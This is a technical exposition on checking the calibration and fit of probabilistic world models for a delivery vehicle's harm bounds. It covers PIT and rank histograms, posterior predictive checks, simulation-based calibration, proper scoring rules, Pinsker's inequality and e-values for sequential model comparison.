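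Measurement error can distort the ranks. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the sensor adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the recorded distances have a standard deviation of 0.58 metres, and even a perfect model will produce a slightly U-shaped rank histogram. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that evaluators should account for such errors. They can do this by adding simulated sensor error to each sample before ranking.

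Counts need an adjustment, because F then rises in jumps. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 that no pedestrian steps into the road in the next minute, 0.3 that one does and 0.2 that two do. The plain PIT could only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, which is not uniform even if the model is right. The randomised PIT spreads each outcome over its own jump:

$$z=F(y^-)+V\,\big[F(y)-F(y^-)\big]$$

Here F(y⁻) is the probability of a count below y, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If one pedestrian steps out, z is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. The length of that interval, 0.3, is the probability the model gives to that count, so z is uniform if the model is right. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves this for forecasts that vary from case to case. It also proves that for a yes-or-no event, a uniform randomised PIT is equivalent to the calibration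 that a reliability diagram tests.

### Dependence over time

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, add the requirement that the PITs be independent of each other as well as uniform. Both properties hold if each one-step forecast is the true distribution given everything that has happened so far, because each PIT is then uniform whatever the earlier ones were.

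Their simulation shows what the extra test detects. They generated 8,000 artificial asset returns in which calm and turbulent periods alternate, fitted models to the first 4,000 and tested them on the rest. One model issued the same distribution every day. Its histogram was almost flat, because the distribution was right on average. But the squared deviations of its PITs from their mean were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because the PITs clustered around the middle in calm periods and moved to the ends in turbulent ones. A model that tracked the turbulence but used normal distributions left no such correlation, but its histogram was slightly uneven. Only the model that tracked the turbulence and used the right distribution shape passed both tests. Diebold and colleagues found similar patterns in 17 years of daily returns on the S&P 500 index.

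The kind of dependence between PITs is a clue to what the model lacks. Suppose the vehicle's brakes lose grip as they heat up, and the model's state leaves out brake temperature. The PITs will stay close to 1 after several consecutive hard stops and will be low after a long quiet stretch. A correlation between neighboring PITs suggests a missing influence on the average distance, while a correlation between their squared deviations from the mean suggests a missing influence on the spread. Even if the histogram is flat, the omission affects a harm bound, because long stops will cluster and three on the same round will be more common than the model predicts.

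Forecasts several steps ahead overlap, so even perfect ones can have correlated PITs. If the model predicts three seconds ahead every second, neighboring forecasts share two seconds of the future, and PITs up to two seconds apart will be correlated. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series into three, each taking every third forecast. The PITs within each series should then be independent if the forecasts are perfect, and an engineer can test each series at a third of the intended false-alarm rate. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A simple method that added recent errors to the latest wind speed had a flat histogram, but its PITs were correlated two hours apart, which overlap cannot explain.

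Correlation makes it harder to test for uniformity, as it does with the tests for reliability diagrams. For this reason, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, advise against formal uniformity tests in most applied work. Hamill would allow them if the samples are far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. For the vehicle, that could mean using one stop per street per day, which would shrink the data set considerably.

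### Wrong forecasts with a flat histogram

PITs that are independent and have a flat histogram do not prove that the forecasts are right. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation based on an example of Hamill's, which can be adapted to the vehicle. Suppose the state of the road shifts the stopping distance by μ metres from its yearly average, and a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre is added to that. Over the year, μ also has a standard deviation of 1 metre. An ideal forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution.

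Hamill's forecaster also knows μ but always misuses it. At each stop it makes one of three errors at random: it predicts half a metre too short, predicts half a metre too long, or states a standard deviation of 1.3 metres instead of 1. The real distance exceeds the stated 90th percentile in 22%, 4% and 5% of these stops respectively, which averages to the correct 10% to the nearest percent. In the PIT histogram, the two opposite biases together produce a U shape and the excessive spread produces a hump, and these nearly cancel. The cumulative distribution of the PITs stays within 0.0032 of uniform, so a standard test would need roughly 200,000 independent stops to detect the difference.

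Another forecaster in the simulation averages the true distribution with a copy shifted by 1 metre in a random direction. Its PITs are exactly uniform, so they can't reveal its error at any sample size. The same is true of a forecaster that ignores the road and always predicts the yearly distribution. In 10,000 simulated cases, all four histograms were essentially flat.

The same failure can occur with counts. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, adapted here to pedestrians, a model issues two forecasts equally often. On some streets, it gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to zero, one and two people stepping out, where the true probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. On the other streets, it gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, where the true probabilities are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The randomised PIT is exactly uniform because the errors on the two kinds of street offset each other. A reliability diagram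 for the event "two people step out" would reveal the problem, since the event happens 37.5% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 25%. The model lacks the stronger property of auto-calibration, which requires that, among all situations given the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Auto-calibration is hard to check for quantities because few situations receive identical distributions.

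Another check, which Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration, compares the average of all the predictive distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. Hamill's forecaster fails it, giving on average a 2.6% chance of a stop more than 3 metres longer than the yearly average when the true figure is 1.7%. Marginal calibration is close to what a harm bound needs when the harm is a stop that exceeds a fixed distance. However, a forecaster that gets the sign of μ wrong, and so predicts short stops on slippery roads, passes the marginal check perfectly but fails the PIT check. The forecaster that always predicts the yearly distribution passes both.

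### The sharpness principle

That last forecaster is as useless to a planner as the one who always states the base rate. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the forecaster with the narrowest predictive distributions among those that pass the calibration checks. In the simulation, the average width of the 90% prediction interval was 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's, 3.68 for the one that mixes in a shifted copy and 4.65 for the one that ignores the road. The evaluator can therefore identify the ideal forecaster from the widths, but not from the histograms. At the wind farm, three methods had 90% intervals that contained between 88% and 90% of the outcomes, but their average widths were 7.5, 6.6 and 5.3 metres per second. The narrowest intervals came from a model that distinguishes between weather regimes.

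The principle rests on a conjecture that no sufficiently calibrated forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one. A counterexample in the same paper shows that a flat PIT histogram is not sufficient calibration for this. Suppose half the stops are on rough surfaces, where the true standard deviation is 1 metre, and half are on smooth ones, where it is 0.1 metres. The counterexample's method gives a model with standard deviations of about 0.72 metres on rough surfaces and 0.36 metres on smooth ones. Its PITs are exactly uniform over all stops, and its average variance is 0.325, compared with 0.505 for the true distributions. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled histogram and the average variance would prefer this model to the truth, although it is overconfident on rough surfaces, where stops vary most. Separate histograms for rough and smooth surfaces would reveal the problem.

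Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, claims to prove that this cannot happen, but the counterexample meets the theorem's assumptions and contradicts its conclusion. The proof treats the PIT as independent of which forecast the model issued, but in the example they are dependent because PITs near 0 and 1 come mostly from the rough surfaces.

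### Outcomes with many dimensions

A world model predicts a whole state, which for the vehicle includes position, speed and the movements of everyone nearby. The PIT measures how much probability lies below the outcome, so it requires outcomes that can be ordered. Stopping distances can always be ordered, but if one stop is longer and another drifts further sideways, neither is simply "below" the other.

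Testing each variable separately misses errors in how the variables are related. Suppose a vehicle's stopping distance and sideways drift have a correlation of 0.8, but the model treats them as independent. If the model has the right distribution for each, both PIT histograms will be flat. But it will underestimate how often a vehicle both stops long and drifts far, which is more likely to cause a collision than either alone. If the two variables are put on the same scale and added, the sum will exceed the model's 90th percentile 17% of the time instead of 10%.

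Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998), in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, avoid the need for a joint ordering by taking the variables in turn. They developed the method for exchange rates, whose correlations change over time. The engineer computes the PIT of the distance, then the PIT of the drift using the model's distribution for drift given that distance, and conditions each further variable on all the earlier ones. If the model is right, the resulting series are uniform and independent of each other. In the example, the two series would be strongly correlated, which exposes the error. The variables can be taken in any order, and N variables have N! orders, or more than 3.6 million for ten variables. A correct model passes in every order, but a fault can be much more visible in one than in another. The method also requires the model's conditional distributions,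 which a simulator that only produces samples does not provide.

A projection reduces the state to one number, such as the smallest gap between the vehicle and any pedestrian, and the engineer draws an ordinary PIT or rank histogram for that number. This works with samples and lets the engineer choose a number directly relevant to the harm specification. The test can detect only errors that affect that number.

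Multivariate ranks use the whole state. The engineer pools nine simulated outcomes with the real one, scores all ten by the same rule, and ranks the real outcome by its score. If the model is right, the ranks are uniform for any rule that treats all ten alike, but the rule determines which errors show up. One common rule scores an outcome by counting the members of the pool that are no larger than it in every variable. Another removes each outcome in turn and measures the minimum spanning tree of the other nine, which is the shortest set of lines that connects them. If the real outcome lies far from the simulated ones, removing it leaves the shortest tree, so a model whose predictions are too narrow produces too many low ranks. Distances between outcomes depend on the units, so a tree computed from positions in metres and angles in radians will mostly reflect the positions unless the engineer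 rescales the variables.

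## What do posterior predictive checks reveal?

A posterior predictive check compares a whole set of records with sets the model simulates, whereas the PIT compares each outcome with its own forecast. The engineer can base the check on any number computed from the records, such as the highest daily count of emergency stops.

The name comes from Bayesian statistics. Most models have parameters whose values nobody knows exactly, such as a vehicle's average number of emergency stops per day. A prior distribution expresses what the engineer believes about them before seeing the data. Bayes's rule turns the prior into a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to the values that make the data likely. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave the check its formal definition, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior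 Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to statistics that depend on the parameters as well as the data. The basic procedure is:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. With that value, simulate a replicate, which is an artificial data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute the chosen statistic on the replicate.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and see where the real data set's statistic falls among the simulated ones.
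5. Report the tail area, which is the share of replicates whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

The tail area is called the posterior predictive p-value. If y is the real data, y_rep a replicate, θ the parameters and T the statistic, then

$$p=P\big(T(y_{\mathrm{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)=\int P\big(T(y_{\mathrm{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid\theta\big)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

A p-value near 0 means the model almost never produces a statistic as large as the real one, and a p-value near 1 means it nearly always does.

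### A model without bursts

Suppose a delivery vehicle makes 200 emergency stops in 100 days. It makes none on 14 days, one on 28, two on 26, three on 19, four on 9, five on 2 and six on 1. On the remaining day, when a street market blocks its route, it makes 11. An engineer models the daily count with a Poisson distribution, which is right if stops occur independently at a constant average rate. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior for the rate is centered on 2 stops per day, with 95% of its probability between about 1.7 and 2.3.

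| Statistic | Real data | Typical replicate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stops per day | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Days without a stop | 14 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the daily count | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Highest daily count | 11 | 6 | 0.001 |

We can check the last p-value by hand. At a rate of exactly 2, a day has 11 or more stops with probability 0.0000083, so the highest daily count in 100 days reaches 11 with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0000083)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0008. Averaging over the posterior raises this to about 0.001, because a rate above 2 raises the chance of a burst more than a rate equally far below 2 lowers it. Only about one replicate in 1,000 reaches 11, so the engineer would need around 100,000 replicates to estimate this p-value well.

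The model predicts a day with 11 stops about once in 330 years. It produces no bursts because it treats stops as independent, whereas a blocked route causes many stops together. This hardly matters for predicting monthly brake wear, which depends on the average. But if the specification forbids more than ten emergency stops in a day, a verifier that uses this model will prove a harm bound that is far too low. The engineer should therefore take the statistic from the safety specification, preferably before looking at the data, because a correct model will fail on some statistic by chance if the engineer tries enough of them.

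The engineer can also use the check to revise the model. One option is to let the rate vary from day to day. If it varies just enough to match the observed variance, the probability that the highest count reaches 11 is about 0.02. That is still low, so the market day probably needs its own explanation, such as a variable for blocked streets.

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting replicates next to the real data whenever possible. In one example, they modelled death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rate rises with age at an increasing pace. The p-value for overall misfit was 6.3%, which is hard to interpret by itself. A plot of nine replicates against the real rates showed that the misfit was mostly at the older ages.

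### Using the data twice

The average was almost certain to pass the check because the engineer estimated the rate from the same 200 stops, so the replicates center on the real average whatever it is. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, object to posterior predictive checks for using the same data to determine the posterior and then to test it.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an extreme example in which the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and the statistic is the sample average. As the sample grows, the p-value converges to 0.5 whether the data are normal or come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. A check using the sample maximum would have detected the error in the Cauchy case.

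Most statistics are less extreme. *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000), which Moran and colleagues draw on, describes the general pattern in large samples. If the statistic is independent of the parameter estimates, the p-value of a correct model is uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be. If the two are perfectly correlated, the p-value is always 0.5. In between, the p-values bunch around 0.5, and statisticians call the check conservative because it flags too few problems. When the squared correlation is 0.5, a correct model gets a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. At that same correlation, a discrepancy that should get a p-value of 0.01 gets about 0.09, and an engineer would probably let it pass.

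The effect is small in the burst example because the market day contributes only 11 of the 200 stops. If the engineer estimates the rate without that day, the p-value for the highest count falls from about 0.0010 to 0.0007.

Posterior predictive p-values can also reject a correct model too often. Meng proved that when data sets are drawn from the model and its prior, the probability of a p-value below α is at most 2α, and *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that this limit is attainable. A 5% threshold can therefore give false alarms up to 10% of the time. The paper finds no useful limit on how conservative the p-values can be.

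### Repairing the check or reinterpreting it

One repair still uses the data both to fit and to check the model, but corrects the p-value. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026), a paper by Hjort and colleagues that first appeared in 2006, simulates many data sets from the prior and the model, computes the p-value for each, and finds where the p-value from the real data falls among them. The result is uniform for a correct model, but computing it requires nested simulation. Moran and colleagues show that this method can still fail to detect a bad model. In their normal and Cauchy example, the original p-value is the same for good and bad models, so no rescaling can separate them. Bayarri and Berger instead propose removing the statistic's influence from the posterior. This solves the problem, but the calculation is often difficult and the engineer must repeat it for each statistic.

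A held-out predictive check is simpler. The engineer computes the posterior from one part of the data and compares the replicates with the other part. In the normal example, the gap between the two parts' averages should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of records in each part. With Cauchy data it does not shrink, so the check rejects the normal model with probability approaching 1 as n grows. Moran and colleagues prove that the held-out p-value for a correct model is uniform in large samples when the statistic is approximately normal. They also tested a regression with 100 coefficients and 50 observations, which overfitted when the prior restrained the coefficients too little. The held-out check rejected the overfitted model, but the ordinary check and two corrected versions did not.

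Splitting the data makes the check less sensitive, because each part is smaller, and the result depends on the split. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), by Li and Huggins, uses several splits to recover some of the lost sensitivity. A split check can also miss rare events. If the market day falls in the part the engineer uses for fitting, the held-out part contains no burst, and the Poisson model may pass.

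Leave-one-out checking loses less data. For each day, the engineer computes the PIT of that day's count under the model fitted to the other 99. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, point out that these PITs are not independent, because any two fits share almost all their data. Tests that assume independence therefore reject too rarely, although the effect vanishes as the sample grows. Tesso and Vehtari compute a p-value at each of many points and combine the p-values with a rule that allows for dependence. A ten-bin histogram of the PITs would still hide the market day, because the last bin would also hold about ten ordinary days.

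Gelman rejects the premise of the objection, arguing in a 2010 post that the check conditions on the data only once, as any Bayesian calculation does. In his 2014 discussion with Sander Greenland, he adds that the p-value needs no correction because it is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data. What matters to him is the purpose of the check, and he prefers using graphs to explore how models misfit over rejecting models at a fixed rate. Bayarri and Castellanos argue in *Rejoinder* (2008), however, that when the data are very incompatible with a model, the parameters adjust to accommodate the misfit, so the replicates are generated from the wrong parameter values.

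Gelman and colleagues consider a model with 200 parameters and 250 observations, and measure misfit by the sum of squared standardised residuals. With the best-fitting parameters, the misfit is 80. A correct model would average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the misfit is three standard deviations too large. In their posterior predictive version, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 30, and the same misfit is unremarkable. They suggest that it may do no harm to practical inferences, which is a reasonable position for a scientist who will keep revising the model. But a safety case relies on a passed check as evidence, and a check that a bad model would also pass provides none. The held-out version is therefore better for a safety case, and the ordinary one is more useful while the model is still being built.

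### Checking the algorithm instead of the model

A poor result in a posterior predictive check can also come from a fault in the software that computes the posterior. Simulation-based calibration, introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), tests that software. The engineer draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set with it, runs the algorithm on that data set to get, say, 99 posterior draws, and records the rank of the original value among them. If the algorithm is correct, the ranks from many repetitions should be uniform, because the original value and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the simulated data. A single run is not enough because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes, a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time.

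Simulation-based calibration checking draws every data set from the model itself and uses no real data, so the Poisson model can pass perfectly even though the real vehicle has bursts. The name can be confusing because "calibration" here refers to the computed posterior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking" because the method only measures departures from calibration and does not produce it.

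The result also depends on which quantity the engineer ranks. An algorithm that ignored the data and returned the prior would give uniform ranks for the parameter. Its ranks for the likelihood, which also depends on the data, would not be uniform, because the true parameter value usually fits the data it generated better than a random draw from the prior does.

Ordinary simulation-based calibration tests the algorithm across all the data sets that the prior makes plausible, but an engineer with one real data set mostly cares whether the algorithm works on that one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore propose a version that checks the computation conditional on the observed data. Both versions require many fits. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) recommends simulation-based calibration for simulators that have no likelihood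 formula, but reports that it requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large simulations with one common inference method.

### Simulators without a posterior

A learned world model usually has no explicit posterior. Training produces a single set of network weights, which the simulator uses for every replicate. *Rejoinder* criticizes checks based on a single estimate for using the data twice and ignoring uncertainty about the parameters. Checking against held-out records avoids the double use but still ignores that uncertainty.

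The missing uncertainty matters when the held-out set is large compared with the training set. Suppose the statistic is an average, the model is correct, and the only parameter is the mean. With equally large training and held-out sets, a test at the 5% level rejects the model about 12% of the time, because the replicates do not reflect the error in the estimated mean. With five times as many training records as held-out ones, it rejects the model about 7% of the time. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, prove more generally that the p-values become uniform only if the training set grows faster than the held-out set.

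Dutta and Moran apply held-out checks to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress each record into a short code and reconstruct the record from it. These networks usually generate new data from codes drawn from a normal distribution, which tends to give too few extreme outcomes. Dutta and Moran instead encode a separate set of real records and generate new data from those codes, so they split the data into three sets, for training, encoding and checking. On artificial data with heavy tails, this produced more realistic extremes, but over 200 trials the p-values still clustered near 0 and 1. They also checked daily returns on the S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices, using as the statistic the share of days when both indices made large moves in the same direction. These p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution, except when a second network generated the codes, possibly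 because it smoothed out the extremes.

A failed check of this kind does not identify the cause, which could be the network's design, its training or the way it generates codes. Passing is evidence only about the chosen statistic. For example, Dutta and Moran's statistic for the two indices ignores the order of the days, so it would not detect a simulator that gets the timing of crashes wrong.

For the delivery vehicle, an engineer could take 100 held-out days, simulate them 10,000 times with the same policy, and record the highest daily count of emergency stops in each replicate. If the real maximum is 11 and no replicate reaches it, the p-value is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and the simulator has failed to reproduce bursts of stops. The check requires a million simulated days but no access to the network's weights.

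## What do proper scoring rules measure?

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty S(Q, y), which depends on the forecast distribution Q and the outcome y. The evaluator averages this penalty over held-out records. If the rule is proper, the average reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish between situations. Calibration checks alone can miss the latter, since a forecaster who always states the base rate passes them, and one who ignores the state of the road can still produce a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, but here a lower score is better.

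A scoring rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution P, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than P itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[S(P,y)\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[S(Q,y)\big]\quad\text{for every } Q$$

It is strictly proper if only P reaches the minimum. The Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, is strictly proper. If r is the true probability, the expected score is

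$$r(1-p)^2+(1-r)p^2=(p-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

The term r(1 − r) does not depend on the forecast, and (p − r)² is zero only when p = r.

The absolute error |p − y| is improper. If the true slip probability is 0.3, forecasting 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.42, while forecasting 0 gives 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in a published criterion for choosing models, which adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance. Its expected value is lowest for a forecast with no variance. Engineers who chose the delivery vehicle's model this way would favor one that predicts a single stopping distance with certainty, and a verifier would conclude that longer stops never happen.

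### Choosing a score

The logarithmic score is −ln Q(y), where Q(y) is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome y. If a collision occurs, a model that gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 6.9 nats, and a model that gave it 1 in 1,000,000 gets 13.8. Their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.999998, so the Brier score hardly separates them.

The difference follows from a representation theorem that Gneiting and Raftery review. Suppose the loss from slowing down is a fraction c of the loss from a slip at full speed. The vehicle should then slow down whenever the slip probability exceeds c. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all values of c. The Brier score weights every c equally. The log score gives c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 250 times as large at 0.001 as at 0.5. The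 log score suits safety decisions better because the loss from slowing down is much smaller than the loss from a collision, so c is small.

For a quantity such as stopping distance, the log score depends on the density the model assigned to the observed value, so it penalises overconfidence heavily. On the wet cobbles in the earlier PIT example, the model predicted 14 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the vehicle took 17. The log score is 2.7, but it would have been 18.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The heavy penalty suits a harm bound, where overconfidence is the dangerous error, but it also means that one faulty sensor reading can decide a comparison between two models.

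Rounded data can also make the log score misleading. If the vehicle logs distances to the nearest 10 centimetres, a model can get an arbitrarily good log score by placing very narrow spikes of density on the possible readings. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probabilities the model assigns to the possible readings, instead of its density, prevents this.

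The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event "the distance is at most x", integrated over every x. With F as the cumulative predictive distribution, and X and X′ as two independent draws from it,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here the indicator is 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. A forecast scores better for placing probability near the outcome, not only exactly on it. The score has the same unit as the outcome, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. For the stop on cobbles it is 2.0 metres, or 2.7 metres with the narrower distribution, so it penalizes a bad outlier far less than the log score does.

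The energy score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several variables by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors, optionally raised to a power between 0 and 2. An engineer can use it to score stopping distance and sideways drift together without choosing an ordering. However, it may change only slightly when a model gets the relationship between the variables wrong. If the two variables have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, a model that treats them as independent has an expected energy score only 3% worse than that of the true distribution, while its expected log score is worse by 0.51 nats.

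Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) emphasize in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that all strictly proper scores have the same best forecast but can rank imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models for tabular data on different scores. They found that the choice of training score affected the models' performance, and that training on a score did not necessarily give the best result on that score.

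Scores can favor the less safe of two wrong models. If the true slip rate is 1 in 1,000, a model that predicts 1 in 10,000 and one that predicts 1 in 100 are both wrong by a factor of ten. The expected log score, where lower is better, exceeds its minimum by 0.0014 nats for the model that understates the risk and by 0.0067 nats for the one that overstates it. For the Brier score, the excess is 100 times as large for the model that overstates the risk. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a proof that a broad family of scores, including the CRPS and the energy score, also treats under- and overestimation unequally. A harm bound fails only when the model understates the risk, so an engineer needs to check the direction of the error as well as the score.

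### Splitting the Brier score

The five-bin table of braking forecasts has an average Brier score of 0.126. Within one bin, the average of (p − y)² equals the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, (p_k − ȳ_k)², plus the variation of the outcomes, ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k). Averaging over the bins and comparing each bin's frequency with the overall frequency ȳ gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{BS}}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

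For the table, this is 0.2304 − 0.10765 + 0.00325 = 0.126. Uncertainty depends only on how often the vehicle brakes. Resolution measures how much the braking frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency, and miscalibration is the average squared gap. A forecaster who always states the base rate of 0.36 has no miscalibration but also no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2304. This forecaster has a better ECE than the model in the table but a much worse Brier score.

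The decomposition also shows that perfect recalibration would lower the score by only 0.00325, so any larger improvement has to come from better information, such as the road surface.

This formula is exact only if all forecasts in a bin are identical, and a model that assigns a different probability to every record has no natural bins. The 2020 paper *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* solves this with isotonic regression, the merging method behind its bin-free reliability diagram. The fitted curve gives a recalibrated probability for each record. The evaluator computes separate average scores for the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score.

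These three parts add up exactly, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative. In the five-bin table the observed frequencies rise from bin to bin, so isotonic regression merges no bins and gives the same numbers as the classical formula. The method also works for any other proper score. For the log score, the table gives 0.653 − 0.263 + 0.013 = 0.404 nats, with the parts in the same order and a difference of 0.001 due to rounding.

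The same paper applies the method to 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. The European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 52 detailed physical simulations, had a Brier score of 0.266, which is worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the base rate every day. A simple statistical forecast scored 0.206. The ensemble's resolution was 0.044, so the simulations contained some information about rain, but its miscalibration was 0.066. The sample is small, and the method probably overstates the miscalibration because it fits the recalibration curve to the same 86 days.

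### From the log score to a harm bound

The log score is directly connected to the total variation distance in the harm inequality. Let P again be the true distribution and Q the model's. The difference between the model's expected log score and the best possible one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\ln Q(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\ln P(y)\big]=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

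This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality, a classical result in information theory, turns it into a bound on the distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

To see why, take a single yes-or-no event with true probability r and stated probability p. The derivative of the divergence with respect to p is (p − r)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of 2(p − r)² is 4(p − r). Since 1/(p(1 − p)) is at least 4, the divergence grows at least as fast as 2(p − r)² as p moves away from r. Both are zero at p = r, so the divergence is always at least 2(p − r)². For a distribution over many outcomes, choose the event for which the model's probability is furthest from the true one. Recording only whether that event happened cannot increase the divergence, so the full divergence is also at least 2(p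 − r)², where p and r are now the stated and true probabilities of that event.

An excess of 0.01 nats therefore allows a total variation distance of at most 0.071. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 10⁻⁶ requires an excess of no more than 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, which no realistic test could establish. The distance has to be bounded through an inequality because no proper score has total variation as its excess. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, among the f-divergences, a family that includes total variation, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence corresponds to a proper score.

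Pinsker's inequality is also much looser than necessary when the harm is rare. An engineer can get a tighter bound by applying the yes-or-no divergence to the harm event. If the model gives harm a probability of at most 1 in 1,000,000 and the excess over whole delivery rounds is 0.01 nats, the real probability of harm is at most about 0.0016, compared with the bound of 0.071 from Pinsker's inequality. Guaranteeing that the real probability is below 2 in 1,000,000 requires an excess below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, which is still very small but roughly 200,000 times larger than the figure from Pinsker's inequality.

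### Why a score cannot certify a model

Engineers cannot calculate the excess from data, because the formula subtracts the expected log score of the true distribution, which nobody knows. The average score of 0.404 nats for the braking forecasts combines the model's errors with the randomness of the world. The excess is 0.013 nats if the recalibrated frequencies are the best possible forecasts, but the full 0.404 nats if braking is fully predictable from something the model ignores, such as the traffic lights ahead. More data of the same kind will not show which is true. Gopalan and Hu similarly note that a large squared error can mean that nature is random, or that it is deterministic but too complex for the class of models being considered.

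The unknown term cancels when an engineer compares two models on the same records, so the difference between their average log scores estimates the difference between their divergences from the truth. Scores can therefore rank models, but the better model may still be far too inaccurate for a harm bound. The records must be the same because a mediocre model tested on quiet rounds can easily score better than an excellent one tested outside schools at closing time. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which divide each score by that of a reference forecast to adjust for such differences, are generally improper.

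### Comparing models while data arrive

An operator whose vehicles are already on the road may want to stop comparing two models as soon as the answer is clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms. If the operator runs a 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, two equally good models will appear to differ about 19% of the time.

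E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data. Its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to compare probability forecasts.

A simple version tests the hypothesis that the current model's expected Brier score is at least as good as the new model's at every record. The operator starts with an e-value of 1. After each record, they compute D, the current model's score minus the new model's, and multiply the e-value by 1 + λD, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed before the record arrives. Since D lies between −1 and 1, the e-value never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it, so the probability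 that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the e-value after every record and stop at any time.

The e-value would typically reach 20 after about 40 records if the current model is the constant forecast of 0.36, the new model is the five-bin model and λ = 1. The records need not be independent, which is a considerable advantage with driving data. A large e-value shows only that the new model was expected to do better at some of the records, so the new model may not do better in future.

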